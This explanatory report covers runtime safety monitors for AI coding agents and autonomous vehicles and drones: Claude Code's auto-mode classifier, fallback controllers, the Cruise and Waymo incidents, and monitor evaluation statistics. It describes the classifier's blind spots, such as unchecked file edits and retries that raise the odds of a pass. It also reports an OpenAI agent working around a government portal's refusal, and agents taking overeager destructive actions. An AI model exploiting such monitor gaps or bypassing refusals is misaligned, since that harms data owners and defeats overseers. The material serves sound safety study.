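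None of these three studies tested judges that approve or block an agent's commands. They give good reason to doubt that a second model is an independent check, but they don't show how much this reduces protection. Tang and colleagues' separate check helped a lot even though the judge and the agent were the same model.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode combines fixed permissions with a separate judge. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents it as a middle path between asking the user about every command and skipping all checks. It sorts actions into three tiers:

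1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run at once. So do actions that the user has specifically allowed, but auto mode ignores rules broad enough to allow any code.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, because developers can review them through version control, which records every change.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to an approval classifier, a language model that decides whether the action may run without asking the user.

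When Anthropic described the design, the classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6, and the agent could run on Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6. The classifier and the agent could therefore be the same model and make the same mistakes.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the exact commands the agent has issued. Claude Code removes the agent's own explanations, because a persuasive sentence such as "the user implicitly approved this" could mislead the classifier. It also removes the results of commands, since a web page or file might contain planted instructions. Without this information, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

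When Anthropic included the explanations and results, the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions. It missed the fewest when Anthropic removed the user's messages along with the explanations and results, but it then blocked things the user had plainly requested. By August 2026, Anthropic had added some facts about the surroundings to the classifier's input, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

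In the case of the branches, the user's message mentions old branches, and the agent's command would delete a list of them from the shared server. In the fast stage, the classifier answers only yes or no to whether it should block the command, and it is instructed to block when in doubt. If the answer is no, the command runs. Here the answer should be yes, so the slow stage begins, and the same model reasons step by step about the same information. It checks the command against more than 20 rules about what to block, then a list of exceptions, then what the user authorised. The deletion is irreversible, and the request was too vague to cover the shared server, so the classifier blocks the command.

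The drone system AESOP uses the same order, with a fast check that decides when to query a slower model. AESOP does this so that the drone can respond in time, whereas the main benefit for a coding agent is less computation, because the classifier reasons only about the few commands that the fast stage flags.

After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block, so it usually needs one more attempt after a false alarm. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user. If there is no one to ask, it stops.

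Allowing retries also gives a harmful action more chances to get through. If three versions of the same action each had an independent 17% chance, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. Real attempts aren't independent, since the classifier also receives the earlier commands, which may make it more likely to block later ones.

Auto mode is designed to treat a user's request as permission. In an outside test, *Ajar* (2026), it allowed every command presented to it when the user's message contained the instruction to run that command. Anthropic has since said that the classifier should never approve one type of action, sending code or secrets to an outside service.

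In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, a much harder set than ordinary work. Auto mode let most of the unauthorised actions through, partly because the agent could achieve the same results with file edits that the classifier never checks.

### How much do 52 cases show?

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real overeager actions.

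| Setup | False alarms (10,000 actions) | Misses (52 overeager actions) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The slow stage can only clear commands that the fast stage has flagged. It cut false alarms from about 850 to about 40, but it also cleared some of the overeager actions that the fast stage had caught.

A miss rate of 17% means about nine of the 52 actions. With so few cases, the true rate could be quite different. For a measured share p of n cases, a standard 95% interval, called the Wilson interval, is:

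[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where z = 1.96. With p = 9/52 and n = 52, it runs from 9% to 30%. The same formula for 40 false alarms in 10,000 gives 0.3% to 0.5%, so Anthropic knows far more precisely how often the classifier interrupts harmless work than how often it lets an overeager action pass. Dangerous actions are rare, and this limits tests of many kinds of monitor.

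The interval assumes a random sample of overeager actions, but the 52 cases include only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards. Actions that nobody noticed are missing, and they may also be harder for the classifier to detect.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For instance, one user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

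### Approval fatigue

Whether a miss rate of 17% is acceptable depends on the alternative. Before auto mode, Claude Code asked the user to approve each command, and users approved 93% of these requests, or 97% in a later count. Most of the requests were probably harmless, but people who approve dozens of harmless commands a day may stop reading them, a problem called approval fatigue. Users do seem to think harder about larger decisions. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for whole tasks.

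In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of auto mode with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers worked on code in an environment set up for the study. They knew it was a test but not what it measured. Partway through each session, researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded the tester's answer. Auto mode judged the same commands.

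The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often only one of the two blocked a command, which is enough to work out the full table:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either these people, working in this way, or the auto mode classifier could have stopped a command, together they would have blocked 943, only six more than auto mode alone.

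The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's blocking rate didn't change with the length of the session.

The study has several limits. Anthropic ran it on its own product and published it while making that product the default. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and a developer whose company depends on a database might read a request more carefully than someone paid to work on an artificial project. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas overeager actions are often hard to judge because they are close to what the user wanted. Anthropic also gave no false alarm rate for either side. A program that blocked everything would have stopped all 1,053 commands, though the 0.4% measured earlier suggests that auto mode doesn't do this.

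So the result is good evidence that approving actions out of habit is a weak safeguard, but not that auto mode is better than careful review. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Data from real use support the same conclusion, but less certainly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode included a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

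Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's paid plans that month. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

### When another system says no

Auto mode counts its own refusals, but the systems an agent uses can also refuse its requests. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine visited a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the portal refused to give the agent certain information, and the agent found a way around the block. It obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. Cyprus Mail's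 *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't notify the government until 10 September.

The agent's task included looking up public statistics. The portal's refusal indicated that the agent lacked permission, so trying another route to the same information was a different kind of action, even if the request looked ordinary. The user couldn't have given permission either, since the data belonged to the Australian government. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that the system should have treated a refusal followed by a new attempt as a red flag.

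To do this, a monitor needs information about the refusal. Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not their results, so it would have to infer the refusal from what the agent does next. This is sometimes possible. In one of Anthropic's examples, a command failed a safety check and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check, which is visible in the command. A second web request may contain no such clue.

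A designer could pass the monitor only an "access denied" error code, without the text of the page, which might contain planted instructions. The monitor could then pause any new attempt to reach the same data until it had established who can grant access and whether they have. But websites also refuse requests for trivial reasons, such as too many visits in a minute, so stopping the agent after every error would cause many false alarms.

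Someone must also define an agent's authority before it can be checked. Arora warns that many organisations deploy agents without specifying what they may do, which leaves monitors to check against "a vague, unwritten sense of 'good behaviour'".

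## What should a system do once a monitor raises an alarm?

A drone in the air or a car in traffic usually can't just wait after an alarm the way a coding agent can, so its designers must decide in advance what it will do. It can hand control to a simpler program, stop, or ask a person for help. Any of these responses can go badly even when the alarm was correct.

### A simple controller in reserve

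The standard design for handing over control is the Simplex architecture, part of a family of methods called run-time assurance. It pairs a complex controller with a simple one. The complex controller performs well, but nobody has proved it safe, often because it contains a neural network. The simple controller is more cautious, and engineers have verified it. A decision module monitors the machine and switches to the simple controller when necessary.

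*Certified Control* (2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example of a system with a backup controller. The main controller optimises flight over a wide range of conditions, while the backup, based on the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, which stops military aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up.

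The switch has to happen before the machine is in danger. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) calls a state recoverable if the simple controller could take over there and keep the machine within its safety limits from then on. A car travelling at 60 miles per hour one metre from a wall hasn't hit anything yet, but its state is not recoverable. If R is the set of recoverable states and x′ is the state after one more interval under the complex controller, the rule is:

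keep the complex controller if x′ ∈ R; otherwise switch now

Engineers can rarely calculate R exactly. If their estimate is too large, the system may switch too late, and if it is too small, the simple controller takes over when nothing is wrong. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) therefore treats the switching rule, including the rule for switching back, as the critical part of the design.

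Proving in advance that even the simple backup controller is safe can be hard. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace this proof with a check during operation. Before carrying out a command, the system computes the path the backup would follow afterwards and accepts the command only if the whole path is safe. Otherwise it follows the last path that passed. In one case study, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, although they sometimes produced unsafe commands. AESOP's planner, described earlier, also keeps a recovery path ready at every step.

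These guarantees depend on the switch and the backup working. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) adds that duplicating a learned component gives little protection, because the copies tend to share the same faults. It favours backups that use different algorithms or sensors. If both controllers estimate a drone's position from the same camera and the sun blinds it, the backup will also land the drone in the wrong place.

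### How much warning does a fallback need?

The monitor's own delay reduces the time left for recovery. For a machine moving at speed v that can brake at rate a, the stopping distance is:

d = v·t + v² / (2a)

Here t is the total delay between a hazard coming into range and the brakes taking effect.

Suppose a delivery drone flies at 10 metres per second, can brake at 4 metres per second squared, and can detect a cable 18 metres away. Its monitor takes a reading every 0.2 seconds and needs 0.1 seconds to process it. The motors need another 0.1 seconds to respond. To reduce false alarms, the monitor waits for three suspicious readings in a row.

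In the worst case, the cable comes into range just after a reading, so the third suspicious reading comes 0.6 seconds later and the total delay is 0.8 seconds. The drone travels 8 metres during the delay and needs another 12.5 metres to brake, a total of 20.5 metres, so it hits the cable at about 4.5 metres per second. Because of the delay, its state was already unrecoverable when the cable came into range.

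If the monitor acted on a single reading, the delay would be 0.4 seconds and the drone would stop after 16.5 metres, just short of the cable, but it would also brake for more false alarms. Alternatively, the operator could keep the three readings and limit the speed to 9.2 metres per second. The calculation has to use the longest plausible delay, because if it used the average, the drone might not stop in time when the delay was longer.

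### When stopping is the wrong action

Many systems stop when they are unsure. This works only if the machine can safely stay where it stops. A drone on the ground usually can, but a hovering drone will run out of battery, and a car may stop on a railway crossing or in front of an ambulance.

Engineers of self-driving cars call the goal of such a fallback a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the remaining risk need not be minimal, because the term means only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash.

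Designers can give a car several fallbacks to suit different problems. Cruise, a robotaxi company, sorted its cars' malfunctions into five levels. At the lowest level, a car could keep working until the end of its shift. At the third it pulled over, and at the fifth it stopped quickly in its lane. A car's response to a collision also depended on what its software inferred about the impact. In October 2023, a wrong inference led one of Cruise's cars to move when it should have stayed still.

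### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody inside and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian crossing ahead of them against the signal passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate, and a regulatory filing by Cruise (2024) includes a redacted version of Exponent's report. The times below are measured from the Cruise car's first contact with her.

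| Time | What happened | What the car's software did |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hit the pedestrian | Predicted that neither would enter the car's path |
| −0.78 s | She landed about 6.6 metres ahead of the car | Had not yet ordered braking |
| −0.25 s | The car was travelling at 19.1 mph | Detected an obstacle, then ordered braking and steering |
| 0 s | The car hit her at 18.6 mph | Registered a collision, but at the side of the car |
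| 1.78 s | The car stopped with her underneath | Selected a move to the edge of the road |
| 1.83 s | The car moved off, dragging her | Detected her legs briefly, but did not track them |
| 5.8 s | The left rear wheel was out of step with the others | Classed the car as degraded and ordered a stop |
| 8.8 s | The car stopped for good | |

The car dragged her about 20 feet (six metres), at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Exponent traced this to the software misclassifying the collision as a side impact. Just before contact, the lidar sensors could detect little more than her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal collision, but for a side collision it selected a gentler response, stopping in the outermost lane, away from traffic.

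The car was already in the outermost lane. But its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software did not classify its position as a suitable place to stop. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

The software failed to recognise the pedestrian as a person, but this did not cause the second movement, because after a collision it treated anything other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. Exponent also found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, and the fallback worked as its designers intended, although they had designed it for a different accident.

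The car finally stopped because her body had disturbed the rotation of a wheel, which raised an alarm. Koopman notes that without that alarm, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but that an alert driver would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman is more critical of the car over the first impact. Exponent itself calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed, would have avoided the collision.

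Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that after any collision a car should wait briefly for such help and should not move until it has established where everyone nearby is, including anyone under the car. He suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to clear the road quickly because of public anger at stranded robotaxis. His analysis relies on reports that Cruise paid for, and he advises readers to assume that these reports present the company as favourably as possible.

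### Asking a person

A system that can ask for help needs a rule for when to ask. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced a method called KnowNo, in which a robot asks when several actions remain plausible. A language model proposes a few possible next steps, to which the system adds the option "none of these". The model then gives each option a probability p(y), and the robot keeps the options that meet a threshold:

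C = {y : p(y) ≥ 1 − q}

If C contains exactly one proposed step, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Suppose someone tells a delivery drone to "leave it by the door" of a house with two doors. The model assigns probabilities of 0.51 to the front door, 0.40 to the side door, 0.06 to the garage and 0.03 to "none of these". If the threshold 1 − q is 0.15, only the two doors are above it, so the drone asks which one to use. If the instruction had mentioned the front door, its probability might have been 0.93 and no other option would have passed the threshold, so the drone would have gone ahead without asking.

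Engineers choose q by conformal prediction, described earlier, so that C contains the correct step at a chosen rate, such as 85%, on tasks like those used for calibration. The robot then chooses correctly at least that often, provided the person always answers correctly. A higher rate requires a lower threshold, so the robot asks more questions.

KnowNo measures whether the choice is clear, not whether it is safe. "Land on the roof pad" has one obvious meaning, so the drone might not ask for help even if the roof were on fire. It would ask about the two doors even if the customer didn't care which one it used.

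In *The Concept of Action Criticality in AI Safety*, Spielberg and Azaria (2021) base the decision on harm instead. They rate an action's potential harm, which they call its criticality, from 0 to 1, and the agent asks permission only above a threshold. Making a bed has low criticality, and smashing a laptop with a hammer has high criticality. Asking about every action would be safer in principle, but they note that a robot that asked permission every 30 seconds while cooking dinner would save its owner no work. Frequent requests also lead to the approval fatigue described earlier.

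To set the threshold, people label example actions as needing permission or not. The designers then choose the highest threshold that still catches, say, 95% of the actions that need it. Like calibrating a failure detector on failed runs, this limits misses but not false alarms.

Spielberg and Azaria argue that predicting harm need not take as much intelligence as behaving well, because a criticality model can be crude if it is allowed to overestimate harm. For example, the model can flag any command that involves detergent, and the owner will approve using detergent for laundry but not adding it to a salad.

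The reply doesn't cover Spielberg and Azaria's own example, "Put the baby on the balcony", which contains no dangerous word but could be deadly in freezing weather. They suggest that owners list people and objects that always require permission. The command "land" also contains no dangerous word but could be deadly when the roof is burning. Their paper is a proposal, and they had not yet built or tested a model.

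### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it should cross and waits for the answer.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. A later filing by Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Some lights were out from noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number and answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

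The filing counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without help. Heavy traffic and other drivers' behaviour also stopped cars, so not all of these stops happened at dark signals. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself.

Some of these delays affected emergency services. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that robotaxis delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times and that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but the 1,500 is probably the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area.

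Waymo has since added an alert that detects a sudden rise in requests about dark signals. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context so that they send fewer requests. This should shorten the queue, but it also means remote workers check fewer crossings. During the blackout, police officers directed traffic at some junctions, where treating the dark signal as a four-way stop would be wrong. Waymo's accounts don't include how often remote workers told a car not to cross, so outsiders can't judge how much protection the requests provided.

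Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" and not a failure of the cars' software. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), he argued that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules on remote operations, including requirements for backup capacity for catastrophic failures.

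In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the definition of a minimal risk condition should include a minimum standard. If a car pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, he writes, it arguably shouldn't count as able to handle its own fallback. He also speculates that poor management of the queue of requests could have caused longer delays than a staff shortage alone would have. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which cars received answers may have mattered.

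California's Department of Motor Vehicles and its Public Utilities Commission said they were looking into the incident. Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for the current rulemaking. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company apologised for the disruption but would not say how many remote operators it had per car.

When Waymo applied to expand its service, the commission's staff asked for more information on rider safety during operational disruptions (CPUC, 2026). The commission approved the expansion in August (Sinkewicz, 2026). In November, the motor vehicle department ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, but KTVU (2026) links that order to incidents in construction zones. As of that month, neither regulator appears to have published findings on the blackout itself.

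### How many people does a blackout need?

The number of reviewers needed depends heavily on how often cars send requests. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars, each car encounters 12 dark signals per hour of driving, and a reviewer takes one minute per request. The fleet makes 800 × 12 = 9,600 crossings an hour.

| Crossings that prompt a request | Requests per hour | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 480 | 8 |
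| 25% | 2,400 | 40 |

These are minimum numbers, because they keep everyone busy all the time and leave no spare capacity to clear a backlog.

Now suppose eight people are on duty and the share of crossings that prompt a request jumps from 5% to 25%, perhaps because darkness and heavier traffic lower the cars' confidence. Each moving car now sends a request every 20 minutes on average. The eight people can answer 480 requests an hour, which is enough for only 160 moving cars. If nothing else changes, about 250 cars will be waiting after ten minutes, and the number will level off at 640, with an average wait of 80 minutes.

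Reviewing requests twice as fast would keep 320 cars moving, still fewer than half. Bringing the share back to 5% would solve most of the problem. So would applying one answer to every car at the same junction, but then a wrong answer would also apply to all of them.

### When a whole fleet meets the same surprise

Companies can plan for ordinary requests for help because these requests tend to come at different times. If each of 800 cars independently had a 1% chance of needing help in a given hour, eight would need it on average, and more than 17 would need it in fewer than one hour in 500. A dozen or so remote workers could handle nearly all of these requests, even if each took half an hour.

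During a blackout, self-driving cars that run the same software all encounter traffic lights that are out, so if one car is unsure what to do, hundreds probably will be too. A flood, an error in a shared map or a faulty software update could have the same effect. Testing cars one at a time can show that each responds sensibly without revealing that together they will block a city's streets.

An event that sets off alarms can also disable the fallback. Smith points out that if the power cut had taken down all wireless communications, the robotaxis could not have received remote help. A drone fleet that relied on one company's language model to judge unusual scenes would have the same weakness, because that model could go offline.

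A robotaxi operator can monitor its whole fleet and act before individual cars get into trouble. In November 2026, a storm flooded streets in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, Waymo tracked the storm in advance and reduced the number of cars before pausing the service at about 11 a.m. Even so, one robotaxi blocked a flooded junction and the water disabled another.

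## How can anyone tell whether a monitor is good enough?

Every alarm causes some disruption, such as a cancelled delivery or a question for a remote worker. Whether a monitor is worth that disruption depends partly on how often its alarms are right. When hazards are rare, even an accurate monitor can be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm.

### When hazards are rare

Suppose one in every 10,000 decisions made by a drone fleet is hazardous. The fleet's monitor catches 95% of the hazardous decisions and raises false alarms on 1% of the safe ones. A million decisions would then produce these results:

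| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

There are about 105 false alarms for each real one, so fewer than 1% of alarms are real. This is because the base rate, the share of decisions that are hazardous, is so low that 1% of safe decisions far outnumber all the hazardous ones.

Ignoring the base rate is a common error called the base-rate fallacy. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson applied the idea to computer security, arguing that an intrusion detector needs a very low false alarm rate to be useful. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning detectors still had rates of around 1 in 100, and a few reached 1 in 1,000. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a model for finding malicious commands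 that produced far more false alarms than its developers expected. So many false alarms can keep analysts from noticing the real ones.

If the drone fleet makes 10,000 decisions an hour, its operators will receive about 100 false alarms and roughly one real one in that time. An operator who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 99% of the time. *Thread Homeostasis* (2019), a paper on monitoring safety-critical software, cautions that users learn to ignore warnings, including serious ones. This is the approval fatigue described earlier, with alarms instead of permission requests.

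The acceptable balance between false alarms and missed dangers depends on the system. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* reports that pilots' trust in Auto GCAS, the system that stops military aircraft from flying into the ground, depended on keeping false alarms very low. Many more false alarms are acceptable in lift doors, because failing to detect a person in the doorway is much worse than reopening the doors unnecessarily.

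If the operator raised the threshold until most alarms were real, the monitor would miss many hazards. Suppose its scores follow normal distributions with variance 1, centred on 0 for safe decisions and 3.97 for hazardous ones. A threshold of 2.33 gives the rates above. Raising it to 3.87 would make half of the alarms real, but the monitor would then catch only 54% of the hazards.

Using the monitor only where hazards are more common can reduce the share of alarms that are false without changing the threshold. If one landing in 100 is hazardous and the monitor has the same error rates at landing, it will raise about one false alarm for each real one. But it will no longer detect hazards during the rest of the flight.

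### Why AUROC does not settle the matter

The monitor in the last example has a near-perfect AUROC of 0.998. But AUROC does not depend on how common hazards are, and it combines results from every possible threshold, including many that would trigger alarms too often to be usable.

A monitor with a higher AUROC can therefore be less useful. Suppose two hypothetical monitors rate 10,000 landings, 100 of them hazardous, as low, medium or high risk. Both rate 1% of the safe landings as high risk, 9% as medium and 90% as low. Monitor A rates 20 of the hazardous landings as high risk and 80 as medium, while Monitor B rates 80 as high and 20 as low.

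To find monitor A's AUROC, compare a random hazardous landing with a random safe one, counting a tie as half:

0.2 × (0.99 + 0.01/2) + 0.8 × (0.90 + 0.09/2) = 0.955

For monitor B, the calculation is:

0.8 × (0.99 + 0.01/2) + 0.2 × (0.90/2) = 0.886

The operator can tolerate canceling at most 2% of safe landings, so the drone can cancel only landings rated high risk. If it also canceled those rated medium risk, it would cancel 10% of safe landings.

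Measures of the whole system's performance make the difference clear. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, score the consequences of each prediction in two ways. The safety return S is higher when the outcome is safer, and the mission return M is higher when the system gets more of its work done. They average these scores over the test cases and define three measures:

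- Safety gain = S with the monitor − S without it
- Residual hazard = S with a perfect model − S with the monitor
- Availability cost = M without the monitor − M with it

The first two add up to the total hazard caused by the unmonitored model's errors. For the landings, let S be 0 when the drone makes a hazardous landing and 1 otherwise. Let M be 0 when it cancels a safe landing and 1 otherwise.

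| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.955 | 0.886 |
| Hazardous landings prevented | 20 | 80 |
| Hazardous landings allowed | 80 | 20 |
| Safe landings cancelled | 99 | 99 |
| Safety gain | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Residual hazard | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| Availability cost | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

Monitor B prevents four times as many hazardous landings at the same cost, despite its lower AUROC.

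These figures can also mislead because they treat all hazards as equally serious. Suppose ten of the hazardous landings would hit a person, and the operator counts each of those as 50 times as bad as one of the other 90. The total harm is 10 × 50 + 90 = 590 units. If monitor A catches all ten and monitor B misses them all, A prevents 510 units and B prevents 80. Guerin and colleagues give a similar example with road signs, where mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit is worse than mistaking one speed limit for a lower one.

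### Measuring what happens to the whole system

Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor in a driving simulator. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and the car was meant to brake when its detector found a pedestrian in the danger area. The monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or if detections changed implausibly between frames. The researchers ran the scene 53 times, damaging the images with smoke, sun flare, noise and other faults.

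When evaluated one frame at a time, the monitor appeared to remove about three quarters of the hazard while reducing availability by only 0.065. It did much worse on collisions and driving time. Without the monitor, 15% of runs ended in an accident. The monitor prevented half of those accidents but reduced availability by 80%, because the car stayed stopped after any alarm. A single false alarm early in a run could eliminate all the remaining driving time. The simulated car also stopped instantly, so the test left out braking distance.

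False alarms can reduce safety as well as availability. In another test by the same researchers, a drone had to make an emergency landing, and a monitor checked each possible landing zone in a high-resolution image. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when judged zone by zone, but only about a third when judged by where the drone would have landed. Rejecting a safe zone could leave the drone with no good option, and it then opened a parachute wherever it was. In some images, the drone would have been safer without the monitor.

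*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes a direct way to measure a monitor's effects, which is to run the same scenarios with and without it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends reporting the safe-success rate, the share of trials in which the system completes its task without an unacceptable violation. This rate is zero both for a drone that never takes off and for one that delivers every parcel by flying dangerously close to people, so the survey recommends reporting safe failures and unsafe successes separately.

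### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a monitor catches every hazard in a test. If its true miss rate is p and the n trials are independent, the probability of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a monitor catches all n hazards in a test, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 hazards without a miss, the miss rate could still be about 3%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 hazards without a miss, and below 0.01% takes about 30,000. One miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

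Hazards are hard to collect in ordinary operation. If one decision in 10,000 is hazardous, a fleet would have to make about three million decisions to encounter 300 hazards, and it would face them without a monitor that had been shown to work.

The trials also have to be independent, and 300 pictures of one burning roof are not 300 independent trials. In the runway experiment described earlier, Dario and colleagues kept all pictures of the same runway together when they split their data for training and validation, because those pictures were too similar. Their test set had 2,212 images but only 79 runways. If a monitor missed nothing in such a test, the bound would be 0.14% if each image counted as a trial and about 4% if each runway did. The 4% figure is safer if the monitor tends to succeed or fail on all the pictures of a runway together.

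More seriously, the trials include only the kinds of novelty that someone thought of. Suppose tests show that a monitor misses at most 1% of fires, people and vehicles on landing pads, but 10% of future hazards will be of other kinds. If the monitor misses all of those, its overall miss rate could be as high as:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%

More tests with fires, people and vehicles could never bring this bound below 10%. Nobody knows whether the share of other hazards is 10%, because estimating it would require knowing how often hazards outside the test will occur.

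### Looking for surprises

Engineers can partly answer this by testing a monitor on kinds of task they kept out of training, as the studies of robot failure detectors did. This is closer to the real problem than testing on new runs of old tasks. However, the number of tasks limits the result. A detector that works on ten unseen tasks could still fail on up to about 26% of similar tasks, however many runs of each the engineers record. The tasks may not even be new to the detector. Hodge and colleagues warn that foundation models, which learn from vast collections of data, may already have trained on the examples a test counts as unfamiliar.

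Simulation makes it easy to test a monitor in dangerous situations. Engineers can set a virtual roof on fire, delay a sensor or cut the drone's connection, then repeat the scene with a different monitor. But a realistic-looking simulation may still give the wrong risk estimates, so *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends checking simulated results against physical tests. The survey also recommends grouping generated cases by cause. A thousand fires with different flames may test only one weakness, and they may all lack the smoke that would hide the pad from a real camera.

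Replaying a recorded incident tests a monitor on something that actually surprised a system. Engineers feed the stored sensor data to a new monitor and see whether it raises an alarm in time. The test is strongest when the monitor's builders have not used the incident to choose its rules or threshold. The main limitation is that the recording can't show what would have happened if the system had responded to the alarm. For example, if a drone would have turned away, the rest of the recording no longer shows what its camera would have seen, so a simulation has to supply the outcome. Serious incidents are also rare, and some can't be replayed because the system recorded too little data.

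Near misses, abandoned tasks and human corrections are more common than accidents, so *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends recording them too. These records come from real use, but they contain far more information about false alarms than about misses. People usually review alarms, while a miss may go unnoticed unless it causes harm. With the fleet's monitor, five of the 989,906 decisions without an alarm were hazardous, so reviewers checking those decisions at random would have to examine about 200,000 on average to find one miss.

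A clean record can also mean that the system was rarely used, its operators were cautious or nobody reported the problems. It is better evidence when the operator reports how many hazards the system encountered as well as how many hours it ran. Flying a drone for 10,000 hours over empty fields does not test whether its monitor can detect people on the landing pad.

### Putting a monitor in a safety case

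A safety case combines these kinds of evidence into a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It usually starts with a safety requirement for the whole system, from which engineers derive requirements for each part. The 2025 review by Hodge and colleagues gives detectors of unfamiliar inputs a role at each stage of development:

- During specification, engineers define the operating conditions and set measurable requirements for the detector, such as a maximum false alarm rate at a given detection rate.
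- When preparing data, they use detectors to look for gaps, wrong labels and examples that don't belong.
- During training and verification, they use detectors to find conditions in which the model is unreliable. How often and how accurately it detects unfamiliar inputs can also be part of the criteria for release.
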